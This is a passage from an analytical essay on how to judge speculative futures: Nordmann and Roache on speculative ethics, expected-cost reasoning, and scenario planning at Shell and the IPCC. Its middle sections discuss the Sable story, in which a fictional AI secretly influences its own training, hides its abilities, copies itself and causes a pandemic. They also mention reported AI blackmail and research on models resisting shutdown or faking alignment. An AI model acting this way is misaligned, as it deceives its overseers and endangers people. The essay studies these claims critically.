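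Nordmann takes an example from the debate on ageing. If we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He does not object to that statement, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Trend lines can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on links between brains and computers. At the time of the workshop, paralysed patients could send a computer 40 bits a minute, about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. According to the minutes, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that controlling a device by concentrating hard is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to continue.

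In 2023 research teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported brain implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants detect attempted speech, so Nordmann's distinction between this and reading thoughts still holds. But the extrapolation he criticised was not absurd as a guess about speed. Its partial success doesn't make the original reasoning good, but it is a reason not to treat poor support for a prediction as evidence that it is false.

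Nordmann's other main objection is that ethical concern is a scarce resource. He thought ethicists were discussing machines that might read minds while giving too little attention to deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for tremors and severe depression that uses implanted electrodes and could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. In a book on nanoethics, the editors had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009) reply in *Mind the gap revisited* that time spent on one concern is taken from others.

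Nordmann isn't opposed to all thinking about the future. He contrasts these debates with the one on global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He says nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. In the power-cut example, he would presumably want the utility to find out what its agent can do now before discussing who should go to prison for the blackout.

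### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), summarise her main argument in three steps. Some speculative futures might be very harmful or very good. We ought to work out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and this takes ethical analysis. We therefore ought to give future possibilities ethical consideration. If ethicists waited until a problem had arrived, scientists would have no moral guidance while they could still change direction.

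Roache adds an argument from expected cost, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Some events are so bad that preparing for them has the best net benefits, even though they are very unlikely. The argument at the start of this section lacked this kind of premise. Roache gives the lawsuit against the collider as an example of people taking a remote danger seriously. She also thinks that most people would be horrified if nobody tried to rescue a child trapped in a cave, even if rescuers would probably not find the child alive.

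King and colleagues accept that some speculative futures deserve attention, but say Roache's argument gives no way to identify them, so we would apparently have to imagine and evaluate every one. The lawsuit doesn't show that the plaintiffs' worry was justified. King and colleagues compare it to what the philosopher Stephen Stich called a "Doomsday Argument", in which any chance, however small, of an immense catastrophe is enough to prohibit an activity. The same principle would rule out chemistry, since a newly made chemical might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

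Roache's critics respond to the cave example by imagining several children in several caves, with too few rescuers to search every cave at once. The rescuers could then reasonably go first to the children with the best chance of survival. This is a fair reply, but it uses the same reasoning as Roache's, since the rescuers are comparing probabilities when each life has the same value. Roache also agrees that many speculative possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. She and her critics end up differing mainly over how strongly to favour present problems.

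The history of genetics partly supports both of them. In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, described an imaginary 23-year-old patient in 2010 who takes a battery of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes. King and colleagues report that in 2010 medicine was still well short of this, and that some researchers were asking whether the money would have done more good in campaigns against smoking and obesity. But the project had spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, such as how employers and insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues think this work helped lawmakers prepare suitable rules, even though the forecasts were wrong about the timing.

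### Checking the promises

Nordmann and Rip want ethicists to carry out "reality checks" on what people promise for a technology before they discuss its consequences. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that these checks are needed, but think they should cover more than whether engineers can build the technology. A typical promise also includes claims about how people will use the technology and why they will want it.

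Their example is a chip that lets men test their fertility at home. Press reports made it sound convenient and reliable. In the laboratory, an ethicist could learn that the researchers didn't consider the chip accurate enough to replace more decisive tests, and that one measurement wouldn't be sufficient. Gynaecologists and patients could then explain whether anyone would use it as the designers imagined. For instance, the designers wanted a doctor to give the result, but some men might prefer not to see one.

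Lucivero and colleagues find that claims about what engineers can build are often too bold, while claims about what people will want are too cautious because they assume that values will stay the same. But the contraceptive pill changed attitudes to sex as well as the number of births. A story about 2035 may therefore overstate what machines will be able to do and understate how much people's values will change.

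The same questions would improve the power-cut story. Its author could ask engineers whether the agent would be good enough for a utility to trust, and operators whether they would stop checking it. But Lucivero and colleagues define a plausible claim as one that a particular audience finds credible, and audiences can be wrong. They suggest consulting several kinds of people, which helps more when each group knows something the others don't than when they all got their ideas from the same film.

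Nobody seems to have settled how plausible a future must be before it deserves attention. Hopster, who writes about how values may change, calls possibilities with no serious chance of coming true "a distraction", but adds that people have thought little about what a plausibility requirement should consist of.

### When the probability is unknown or tiny

Roache's argument from expected cost works best when people have figures. In the power-cut example, the probability of a regional blackout over ten years is 0.003. If the blackout would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $3 million. Suppose a second operator would reduce the chance of missing a wrong command from 0.3 to 0.06. The probability of the blackout would then fall to 0.0006 and the expected cost to $600,000, a saving of $2.4 million. If the second operator costs $1 million over the ten years, the utility should pay for one, even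 though the blackout almost certainly wouldn't happen without one.

Without those figures, the utility can work out how high the probability must be to justify the precaution. The second operator removes 80% of the danger, so the precaution is worth more than $1 million if the original probability is above 1 in 800. The managers don't need to know the exact probability if the credible estimates are all above or all below that threshold. But if the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the precaution is worth somewhere between $80,000 and $8 million. The managers then can't decide from the calculation alone, but they know that the probability is the number to investigate.

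Precise figures from experts may not remove the problem. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that a rational person should allow for expert error because experts have made mistakes before, so many decisions that look like choices under risk are really choices under uncertainty. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but their analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong.

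The method works worst when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. Imagine a second story, in which the agent's mistake sets off a series of failures that ends civilisation. Its author values the loss at $1,000 trillion and guesses that the probability is 1 in 100 million. The expected cost is $10 million, more than three times that of the ordinary blackout, so the utility would seem to have more reason to prevent this disaster. But if the author had guessed 1 in 100 billion, the expected cost would be only $10,000, and nobody can learn which guess is more accurate by studying a control room. The author can also make the loss ten times larger by adding a sentence, and we have no way to check that the probability falls by as much. Philosophers call a demand that exploits this problem "Pascal's mugging".

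Hansson's test of alternative effects helps here. If bare possibility is enough, the agent might also one day prevent a failure that would have ended civilisation, a benefit the utility would lose by rejecting it. Without evidence favouring either possibility, the two cancel out, however large the numbers are. They stop cancelling once somebody finds a mechanism or a record that makes one more credible. A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in any given year, but astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters, so the case for tracking asteroids doesn't depend on mere possibility.

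So Roache is right that a low probability doesn't excuse us from preparing. But even an enormous possible loss can't justify a precaution if we have no idea whether that precaution raises or lowers the danger.

### The one percent doctrine

Politicians have tried a simpler rule. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), US Vice President Dick Cheney was in a discussion in November 2001 about reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda leaders. Cheney concluded that if there was even a 1% chance that such scientists were helping the group get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

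He was right that a government shouldn't wait for proof. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city is a terrible danger, and it easily justifies questioning the scientists and guarding nuclear material. The mistake was to treat a 1% chance as a certainty. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, but somebody who treats the loss as certain would spend up to $1 billion to prevent it. People reasonably pay more than the expected loss to insure against ruin, but they don't pay the full price of a house to insure it.

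The rule also makes it impossible to set priorities, because a danger with a probability of 1% gets the same response as one with a probability of 90%. A drastic response has dangers of its own. If an attack on another country has a 1% chance of starting a much larger war, the rule requires the government to treat that war as certain too, so it must both attack and not attack. In practice, officials would probably apply the rule only to the danger they were already thinking about, which is the biased selection that Hansson warns against. Cheney's rule also makes official policy of the step from "if" to "then" that Nordmann complained people take without noticing.

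### Farrell's complaint about AI futures

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar complaint about stories of advanced AI in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* (2026). Many people who write about AI expect a sudden transformation after which either the machines master us or we master them. Farrell thinks this reverses the usual view that the past is fixed and the future is open. In his view, these writers start from a definite future and judge everything in the present by which ending it leads to. He calls AI 2027 "a fine example of the genre".

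He answers that nobody can see the future of AI. Thought experiments can help people think about unknowns, but he considers them only "moderately disciplined guesswork". He says they have gone feral because important policymakers now treat them as settled, and they crowd out other ideas about where technology could go. He thinks this harms democratic debate, since people can't choose between futures they never hear about.

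Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's objection to the academic literature on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently escapes human control. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. The papers rarely discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions that would have to hold before it could happen.

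This is good advice for anyone writing a warning, but the review is limited evidence against the danger itself. It covers only English-language papers listed in two academic databases in September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in blogs and books. Weak papers about a danger also don't show that the danger is small.

The strongest answer to Farrell starts from his own premise that nobody can see the future of AI. If so, nobody can see that it will be ordinary either. Nordmann quotes a 2006 passage in which Bostrom says that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. But in that passage Bostrom concludes only that we should consider the possibility,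 which takes little effort and needs little support. In 2007 Nordmann called human-level AI by 2050 incredible, which few people would do today. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to ignore the subject, although this argument doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the plot of AI 2027.

A reader can take AI 2027 seriously without believing that the future is fixed. Its two endings differ because people at one company make different decisions. Kokotajlo has asked for many more branches by many more writers, and Farrell ends his essay by advertising a $5,000 prize, which he will help judge, for short stories about democratic futures. So they largely agree on the remedy, although Farrell could fairly reply that two endings are still very few and that superintelligence arrives within a few years in both.

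Farrell's point about crowding out is harder to answer, because it concerns the story's effect on public debate and would hold even if every sentence in the story were reasonable. It is also a factual claim, and he offers no measurements to support it. He notes that concern about economic disruption may already be changing the debate, though more slowly than he would like.

Work on a future danger can also reduce a present one. Roache used bacteria that resist every antibiotic as an example of a future problem that deserves work now, and King and colleagues replied that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so new treatments would help with both. Similarly, a second operator would catch a tired colleague's mistakes as well as the agent's. When present and future dangers compete for money or legislators' time, anyone who wants to prioritize the distant one needs to show more than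 that it could happen. They might estimate the likelihood of each step, or argue that many different paths lead to the same kind of outcome.

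## Whether one path can stand for many

A story's path is its particular sequence of events, and its endpoint is the kind of outcome it arrives at. An author can sometimes defend the endpoint while conceding that the path is improbable. Marta's evening, with its heatwave and its harbour lights, will almost certainly never happen. But its author might answer that a region can lose power in a great many ways, that she described one of them only because a story needs particular events, and that readers should still worry about the endpoint.

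Some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion, so we can safely predict that it will have decayed by then. The prediction is safe because the same mechanism, a fixed chance of decay in each second, operates throughout the hour, and because the outcome is the same whichever second the atom decays in. For a story about technology to support this kind of prediction, the possible paths must share a mechanism, and the endpoint must not depend on the details that vary between them.

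### Twenty paths and two hundred

Marta's route to a regional blackout has a probability of 0.003. Suppose engineers find 20 routes, each with that probability, and that none of them makes any other more or less likely. The chance that none of them happens is 0.997^20, or about 94.2%, so the chance of at least one is about 5.8%. With 200 such routes, it is about 45%. A story about one route can therefore be very unlikely even when a regional blackout is almost as likely as not.

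The same route is easy to count twice. The original 0.003 already includes versions in which the harbour loses power first and versions in which the airport does, so a hundred versions like these add nothing to the total. An ice storm that brings down a main line would be a new route.

The routes may also have a step in common. Suppose every one of them leads to a regional blackout only if the grid's relays can't contain a failing line, and the chance that they can't is 0.1. Each route has a 0.03 chance of getting as far as the relays, so its overall probability is still 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. The chance that at least one of the 200 gets that far is 1 − 0.97^200, or 99.8%. But if the relays work, they stop all 200, so the chance of a regional blackout is 0.998 × 0.1, just under 10%.

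| | 20 routes | 200 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Every step independent | 5.8% | 45% |
| Same final step for all | 4.6% | just under 10% |

Adding another thousand routes would not raise the lower right-hand figure above 10%. Showing that the relays fail only 1 time in 100 would lower it to just under 1%, and discovering that nobody ever connected them would raise it to 99.8%. By comparison, proving that Marta's route is impossible would lower the total only from 45.2% to 45.0%, even if the 200 routes are independent. Two people who disagree about the endpoint should therefore focus on how reliable the relays are.

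Even a long list of ways a blackout could happen doesn't show that one is likely, because the list leaves out the futures in which the power stays on.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the path-and-endpoint argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second of the book's three parts is the story of Sable, an AI trained by an invented company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory and can think across 200,000 chips. Galvanic gives it a large set of math problems, and Sable uses the time to work out how to influence its own training. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It later makes other versions of itself, and eventually there is a global pandemic.

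On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and accept that its exact path is very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say they set the story's start as close to the present as possible because a later start would have meant inventing more of the world around it. They expect the real future to be so messy and strange that an accurate account would seem far-fetched to readers, much as social media would have seemed to somebody in 1925. They therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

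They do claim to know the endpoint, which is human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence. They consider this an "easy call", meaning an aspect of the future that almost all pathways lead to. They think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, but they had no room for them, so they sketch three other openings instead. In the first, researchers find a better way for AI to learn or remember. In the second, progress stalls for years before somebody makes the crucial discovery. In the third, AI spreads slowly through the economy without a breakthrough, people patch its faults, and things go mostly fine until an ordinary day when the AIs could win if they acted together.

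A hundred stories might help less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Sable's story and all three alternatives assume that AI has aims that conflict with human survival and enough power to pursue them against our resistance. A reader who doubts either assumption has no reason to change her mind after reading more stories that make it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree, because they say their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book.

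Those arguments hold that developers adjust an AI until it behaves as they want, but have little control over which motives produce the behaviour. A mature AI would therefore want things that nobody chose. If it were also far more capable than people, it would pursue those things and kill everyone as a side effect. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower people, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on one that could.

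People who defend this view often compare it to chess. A beginner can't predict the moves of the best chess program but can be sure of losing to it. The comparison is good if the future is a contest between humanity and a single opponent trying to win, but a large part of the disagreement is about whether it will be anything like that.

A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with other aims would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Suppose the ending requires an unfavourable answer to all three. Someone who gives each unfavourable answer a 95% probability, given the ones before it, would put the probability of the ending at 86%, while someone who gives each 30% would put it at 2.7%. These figures are invented, but two people who agree about every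 detail of Sable's plot could differ this much about how likely its ending is.

### The "unfalsifiable" objection

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attack these common steps in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the chapter on AI motives contains more than 2,000 words of fiction and almost no empirical research. They have an interest in the outcome, since they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

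Barnett and colleagues begin with the AI's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who love ice cream, something nobody could easily have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child in a culture where everybody considers it wrong to lend money at interest, and the child will very probably come to think so too.

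In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI behaving badly, which they take as signs of "alien drives". For example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare.

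They also reject the claim that developers get only one try. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage, when people can notice and fix problems. They argue that noticing and fixing problems has already worked, since language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

The word "unfalsifiable" in Barnett and colleagues' title refers to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. If an AI is helpful, Yudkowsky and Soares say that its developers trained it to seem helpful and that this reveals little about what it wants. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about systems that come before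 superintelligence, and they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

It seems fair to ask a theory that predicts AI catastrophe to make earlier predictions we can check. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2040 can normally say where it will be next month. Physicists are confident about the last hour before a single atom decays because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of other atoms, but we have no comparable record of civilisations building superintelligence. A theory that is hard to test may still be true. Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill people, and that we rarely if ever catch them doing so. If so, the theory is testable, and the disagreement is over whether its supporters accept that test.

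When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought it silly to answer a logical argument by pointing to a lack of empirical evidence, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a future model might find it too. This is a good argument that such deception is possible, but it gives little idea of how likely it is.

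Another commenter called the alien motives a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons. If so, Barnett and colleagues could be right about human drives and the danger would remain. It might be a different danger, though, because a selfish ruler could want to keep people alive as subjects. Fewer paths lead to everyone dying than to people losing control of their future.

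The disagreement over whether there is only one try is harder to settle. Even if progress is gradual, there will still be a first day on which AI could win, as in the story of the ordinary Tuesday. But gradual progress would let developers test their methods on AIs only slightly weaker than one that could win. Those tests would be informative unless an AI behaves well because it knows it would lose.

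### One scenario in depth

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a detailed scenario can be useful even if it is very unlikely to happen exactly as described. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, have taken over almost all jobs. Anders Sandberg, who reviewed the book alongside his own essay *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, quotes Hanson's estimate that this exact scenario has a chance of "much less than one in a thousand". But Hanson expects it to resemble many other futures. He thinks the analysis will be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall.

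So Hanson's path stands only for paths that start from similar assumptions. This is easier to defend than the claim about Sable, but it holds only if small changes in the assumptions have small effects on the results.

He also told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, then every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. He thinks attention should be spread across scenarios more evenly than probability is, because early work on a neglected scenario yields the easy results.

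Sandberg tested this in a simple model, where the benefit is the square root of the share of effort that went into whichever scenario comes true. Suppose there are two scenarios, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If we know those figures, the best split of effort is in proportion to their squares, about 94% to 6%. That is less even than the probabilities, the opposite of what Hanson recommends. But if the figures are pure guesswork, an even split does best. Sandberg still sides with Hanson, because there are very many possible futures and research on most of them quickly brings diminishing returns.

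In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, Hanson recommends starting an in-depth study with a future that is easy to vary, even if it isn't the most likely one. A century without a major war may be improbable, but an analyst can add a war between India and Pakistan to it and see what changes. Starting from a world that already contains that war would make every other variation harder to describe. One reader objected that a set of variations leaves out whatever nobody has thought of, which is true of every method that starts from a list.

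Sandberg mainly criticizes the book because Hanson did too little to show that ems are plausible, which makes it look a bit like the reasoning from "if" to "then" that Nordmann complained of. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to judge his forecasts given the scenario and to leave aside how likely it is. That is reasonable for the 30% figure, which assumes the scenario. The 10% figure does not assume it, so a reader who wants to rely on that figure needs to know how likely ems are.

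The Bryan of the title is Bryan Caplan, another economist. Writing for Econlib (2016), he asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. Hanson answered that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, and challenged him to check five pages at random. A random number generator gave Caplan pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan reconsidered the predictions, assuming that ems would be docile. He still expected more competition and faster growth, though not nearly as fast as Hanson did, and he agreed that few humans would be able to earn wages. But he saw no reason for docile ems to form clans of copies with their own loyalties. Hanson had also predicted that humans would own only a small fraction of all wealth, whereas Caplan expected them to own all of it because the ems would own nothing. He concluded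 that Hanson was about 80% wrong, though he admitted that he wasn't quite sure how to score the predictions.

The score is weak evidence, partly because Caplan was marking an opponent. He also included objections unrelated to docile ems, such as that working from home has done little so far to make cities larger. But the exercise did separate predictions that depend on the ems' personalities from those that depend only on ems being cheap. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson addressed whether the assumption itself is likely. He argued that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will.

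### Changing one assumption at a time

Caplan's exercise works for any story and is close to the robustness check that Sugden describes for economic models. A reader lists the story's assumptions, including unstated ones, and changes one at a time to see whether the ending stays the same. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change that radically alters the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who doubt the Sable story to write their own. In their experience, the optimistic versions need an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the aims its makers want. Critics would dispute that such an AI is unrealistic, but the exercise does lead them to the assumptions that matter.

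AI in Context, which makes videos for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did part of the test when it retold the story in a 40-minute film. According to its list of *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the film, the film made Sable more like existing language models, and the story still ended in disaster. The table adds some changes the film didn't make.

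| In the book | Changed to | Does the ending survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sable reasons in long strings of numbers | It reasons in words | Yes, in the film |
| It is one mind spread over many chips | It runs as many separate copies | Yes, in the film |
| A new training method makes it far more able | Ability grows slowly over many years | Disputed, since developers might correct its faults in time |
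| It has aims that nobody chose | It has the aims its developers intended | No, unless they intended harm |
| It can defeat humanity | It is too weak to do so | No |

The first two results are weaker than they look, because the film-makers wanted the same ending and could write whatever led to it, so a sceptic should retell the story too. For its film, 80,000 Hours also lists research on models that resist being shut down, seem to notice when people are testing them, or pretend to share their developers' aims. That research is relevant to the fourth row, which rewriting the plot can't settle.

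If a second operator has to confirm each command, the blackout can still happen but is much less likely. The tester should therefore ask whether an endpoint is still possible after a change and how far its probability has fallen.

Changing one assumption at a time can also miss causes that substitute for each other. If either the agent or a tired operator could black out the region by giving the wrong command at peak load, removing only one of them leaves the blackout possible. Someone who tried removing each in turn might conclude that neither matters, and would have to remove both at once to see the mistake.

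## How formal scenario planning differs from telling one story

Scenario planners vary their assumptions from the start by writing several contrasting futures instead of one. When there is just one story, a critic can still test it by changing its assumptions after it is finished.

### From nuclear war to oil

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a strategist at RAND, wrote stories about how a nuclear war could begin and what would happen afterwards. He had no cases to study, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events meant to focus attention on causes and the points where somebody has to make a decision. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) still use that definition in *Polyscene*, a paper on automating scenario planning.

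A large set of stories can still contain very little variety. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to begin. Planning for a surprise attack favours keeping missiles ready to fire at once, and Kanwisher argues that this made an accidental war more likely.

Pierre Wack made scenario planning famous in business through his work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. He thought his team's first scenarios failed because they only combined uncertainties that managers already knew about. For the next set, the team looked for events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet appeared. Wack compared these to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone predict floods downstream a few days later. In the oil market, demand kept rising,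 while some exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to pump more. By 1972, one group of Shell's scenarios had producers restricting supply. In another group, growth continued without a crisis, which the planners said would take a lot of luck.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil supplies during a war with Israel, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Wack claimed that Shell's managers understood the new situation and adjusted their investment in refineries sooner than their rivals. Admirers add that Shell went from one of the weakest of the seven big Western oil companies to one of the strongest.

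Most of the evidence for this comes from people who worked on the scenarios. Wack told the story in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, and Peter Schwartz, who later led the Shell team, retold it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, wrote a 2012 article about "what really happened" because he thought many accounts were wrong.

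Good evidence supports the claim that Shell's leaders had thought about a supply crisis before it came. It is much harder to show that this made the company richer, because nobody can know how Shell would have done in the 1970s without scenarios. Others saw the danger without Wack's method, including James Akins, an American diplomat who published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973 with the subtitle "This Time the Wolf Is Here". In 1995, public anger at Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage buoy in the Atlantic surprised the company, even though it had been writing scenarios for more than twenty years. People retell the story of 1973, like that of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, partly because it turned out well.

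### Four control rooms

Schwartz's book popularised a procedure that many organisations still follow. It starts with a decision, such as what kind of control room our utility should build for the next ten years. The planners list the forces that could affect the decision, including peak demand, hotter summers, the agent's reliability, new regulations and the supply of trained operators. They rank these by importance and uncertainty, then pick two that score high on both, perhaps the agent's reliability at peak load and the growth of demand.

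Two uncertainties with two values each give four futures. The planners write a story for each one. Marta's evening, for example, is the story for the future in which the agent is unreliable and demand grows fast. Then they test the utility's options in all four futures. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars over ten years, including the expected damage from blackouts. As before, a second operator costs $1 million and prevents 80% of that damage.

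| Future | Agent switches alone | Agent and second operator | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, slow growth | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Reliable agent, fast growth | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Unreliable agent, slow growth | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Unreliable agent, fast growth | 43 | 12 | 14 |

The planners can compare the options without knowing how likely each future is. For each future, they find the cheapest option and calculate how much more each of the others would cost. Letting the agent switch alone could cost $31 million more than the cheapest option, and rejecting the agent could cost $11 million more. Hiring a second operator would never cost more than $1 million extra, so a cautious utility would choose it.

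The planners also choose warning signs that would show which future is arriving. The utility could count the commands the second operator corrects each month and the applications to connect new data centres. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for AI policy. For example, if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments would need to revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

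Abdelwahed and colleagues write that planners expect each story to be plausible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision, and a challenge to what the organisation already believes. In their simplified model of the Shell exercise, for instance, a story would contradict itself if an embargo stayed in force after the cartel behind it had split. The stories also have to differ in structure, so four stories about a blackout that differ only in the weather would not be enough.

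Even a good set of scenarios leaves out a lot. The utility's neighbours might buy the same software and suffer the same failure on the same evening, but this doesn't appear in the table because the planners chose two other uncertainties.

### Whether to give the futures probabilities

Leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, except that nobody has to justify that number. If the planners had left out both futures with an unreliable agent, letting the agent switch alone would have been the cheapest option in every remaining future.

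Many planners in Wack's tradition still refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. They fear that managers would plan only for the most likely one, and they doubt anyone has a sound basis for the numbers.

A full story is too improbable for its probability to be much use, but planners can assign a probability to each type of future. The probabilities of the four types in the table have to add up to one. People need to check this, because the probabilities Tetlock's specialists gave added up to more than one.

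The figures can change the decision. Suppose slow and fast growth are equally likely, whether or not the agent is reliable. Letting the agent switch alone is then cheapest on average if the chance that it is unreliable is below 1 in 20, and hiring a second operator is cheapest above that. If good trials put the chance at 1 in 500, the cautious choice would waste nearly $1 million.

### The same argument about the climate

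In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, in four families with different stories about population, the economy and technology. It gave none of them a probability. The next year, it used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, an article in *Nature*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that governments need to know whether warming of 5.8°C is about as likely as 3°C or much less likely, and would guess if the experts refused to tell them. Such guesses can differ a lot. Someone who considers every value in the projected range equally likely would put the probability of more than 3.5°C of warming at 52%. Someone who thinks 2.5°C is the most likely value, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at either end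 of the range, would put it at 36%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They wrote that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that scenarios are very different. They worried that Schneider's approach would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

Their view of probability seems too narrow, since people can make sensible bets on events that happen only once, such as an election. But scenarios have a special difficulty, because emissions depend on what governments do, and governments read the scenarios. If governments believe a forecast that dangerous warming is likely and cut emissions in response, the forecast becomes wrong. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by forecasting what would happen under each of several policies.

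In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C without new climate policies. This range is narrower than the IPCC's because the extremes occur only when certain conditions combine, such as very high emissions and a climate that is very sensitive to them. But nobody had shown that the scenarios were equally likely.

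### Storylines without probabilities

Other climate scientists leave out probabilities on purpose. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future ones, with no probability assigned in advance. For example, researchers can take a heatwave that happened, keep the winds that caused it, and calculate how hot it would have been in a warmer world. Scientists know a lot about how warming affects temperature and moisture, but much less about how it will change the winds. Averaging over models that disagree about the winds can hide a serious local danger.

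Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd applied this to European winters in 2017. Climate models disagree about how much drier the Mediterranean will get, partly because they differ on how much the upper air over the tropics will warm and how the winds circling high above the Arctic will change. Zappa and Shepherd made storylines by combining these two changes in different ways, much as a business planner would. A water manager can test a reservoir against the driest storyline without knowing how likely it is.

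These storylines are much better supported than Marta's evening, because physics connects the steps and other scientists can repeat the calculations. But the manager still learns only what happens if the winds change in a certain way, and may need at least a rough probability of that change to decide whether a larger reservoir is worth the money.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate modellers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations and named each after the extra heating it would cause in 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, leads to 8.5 watts per square metre. The story behind it has about 12 billion people, slow technical progress and enormous growth in coal use. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated it as what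 would happen if governments did nothing new.

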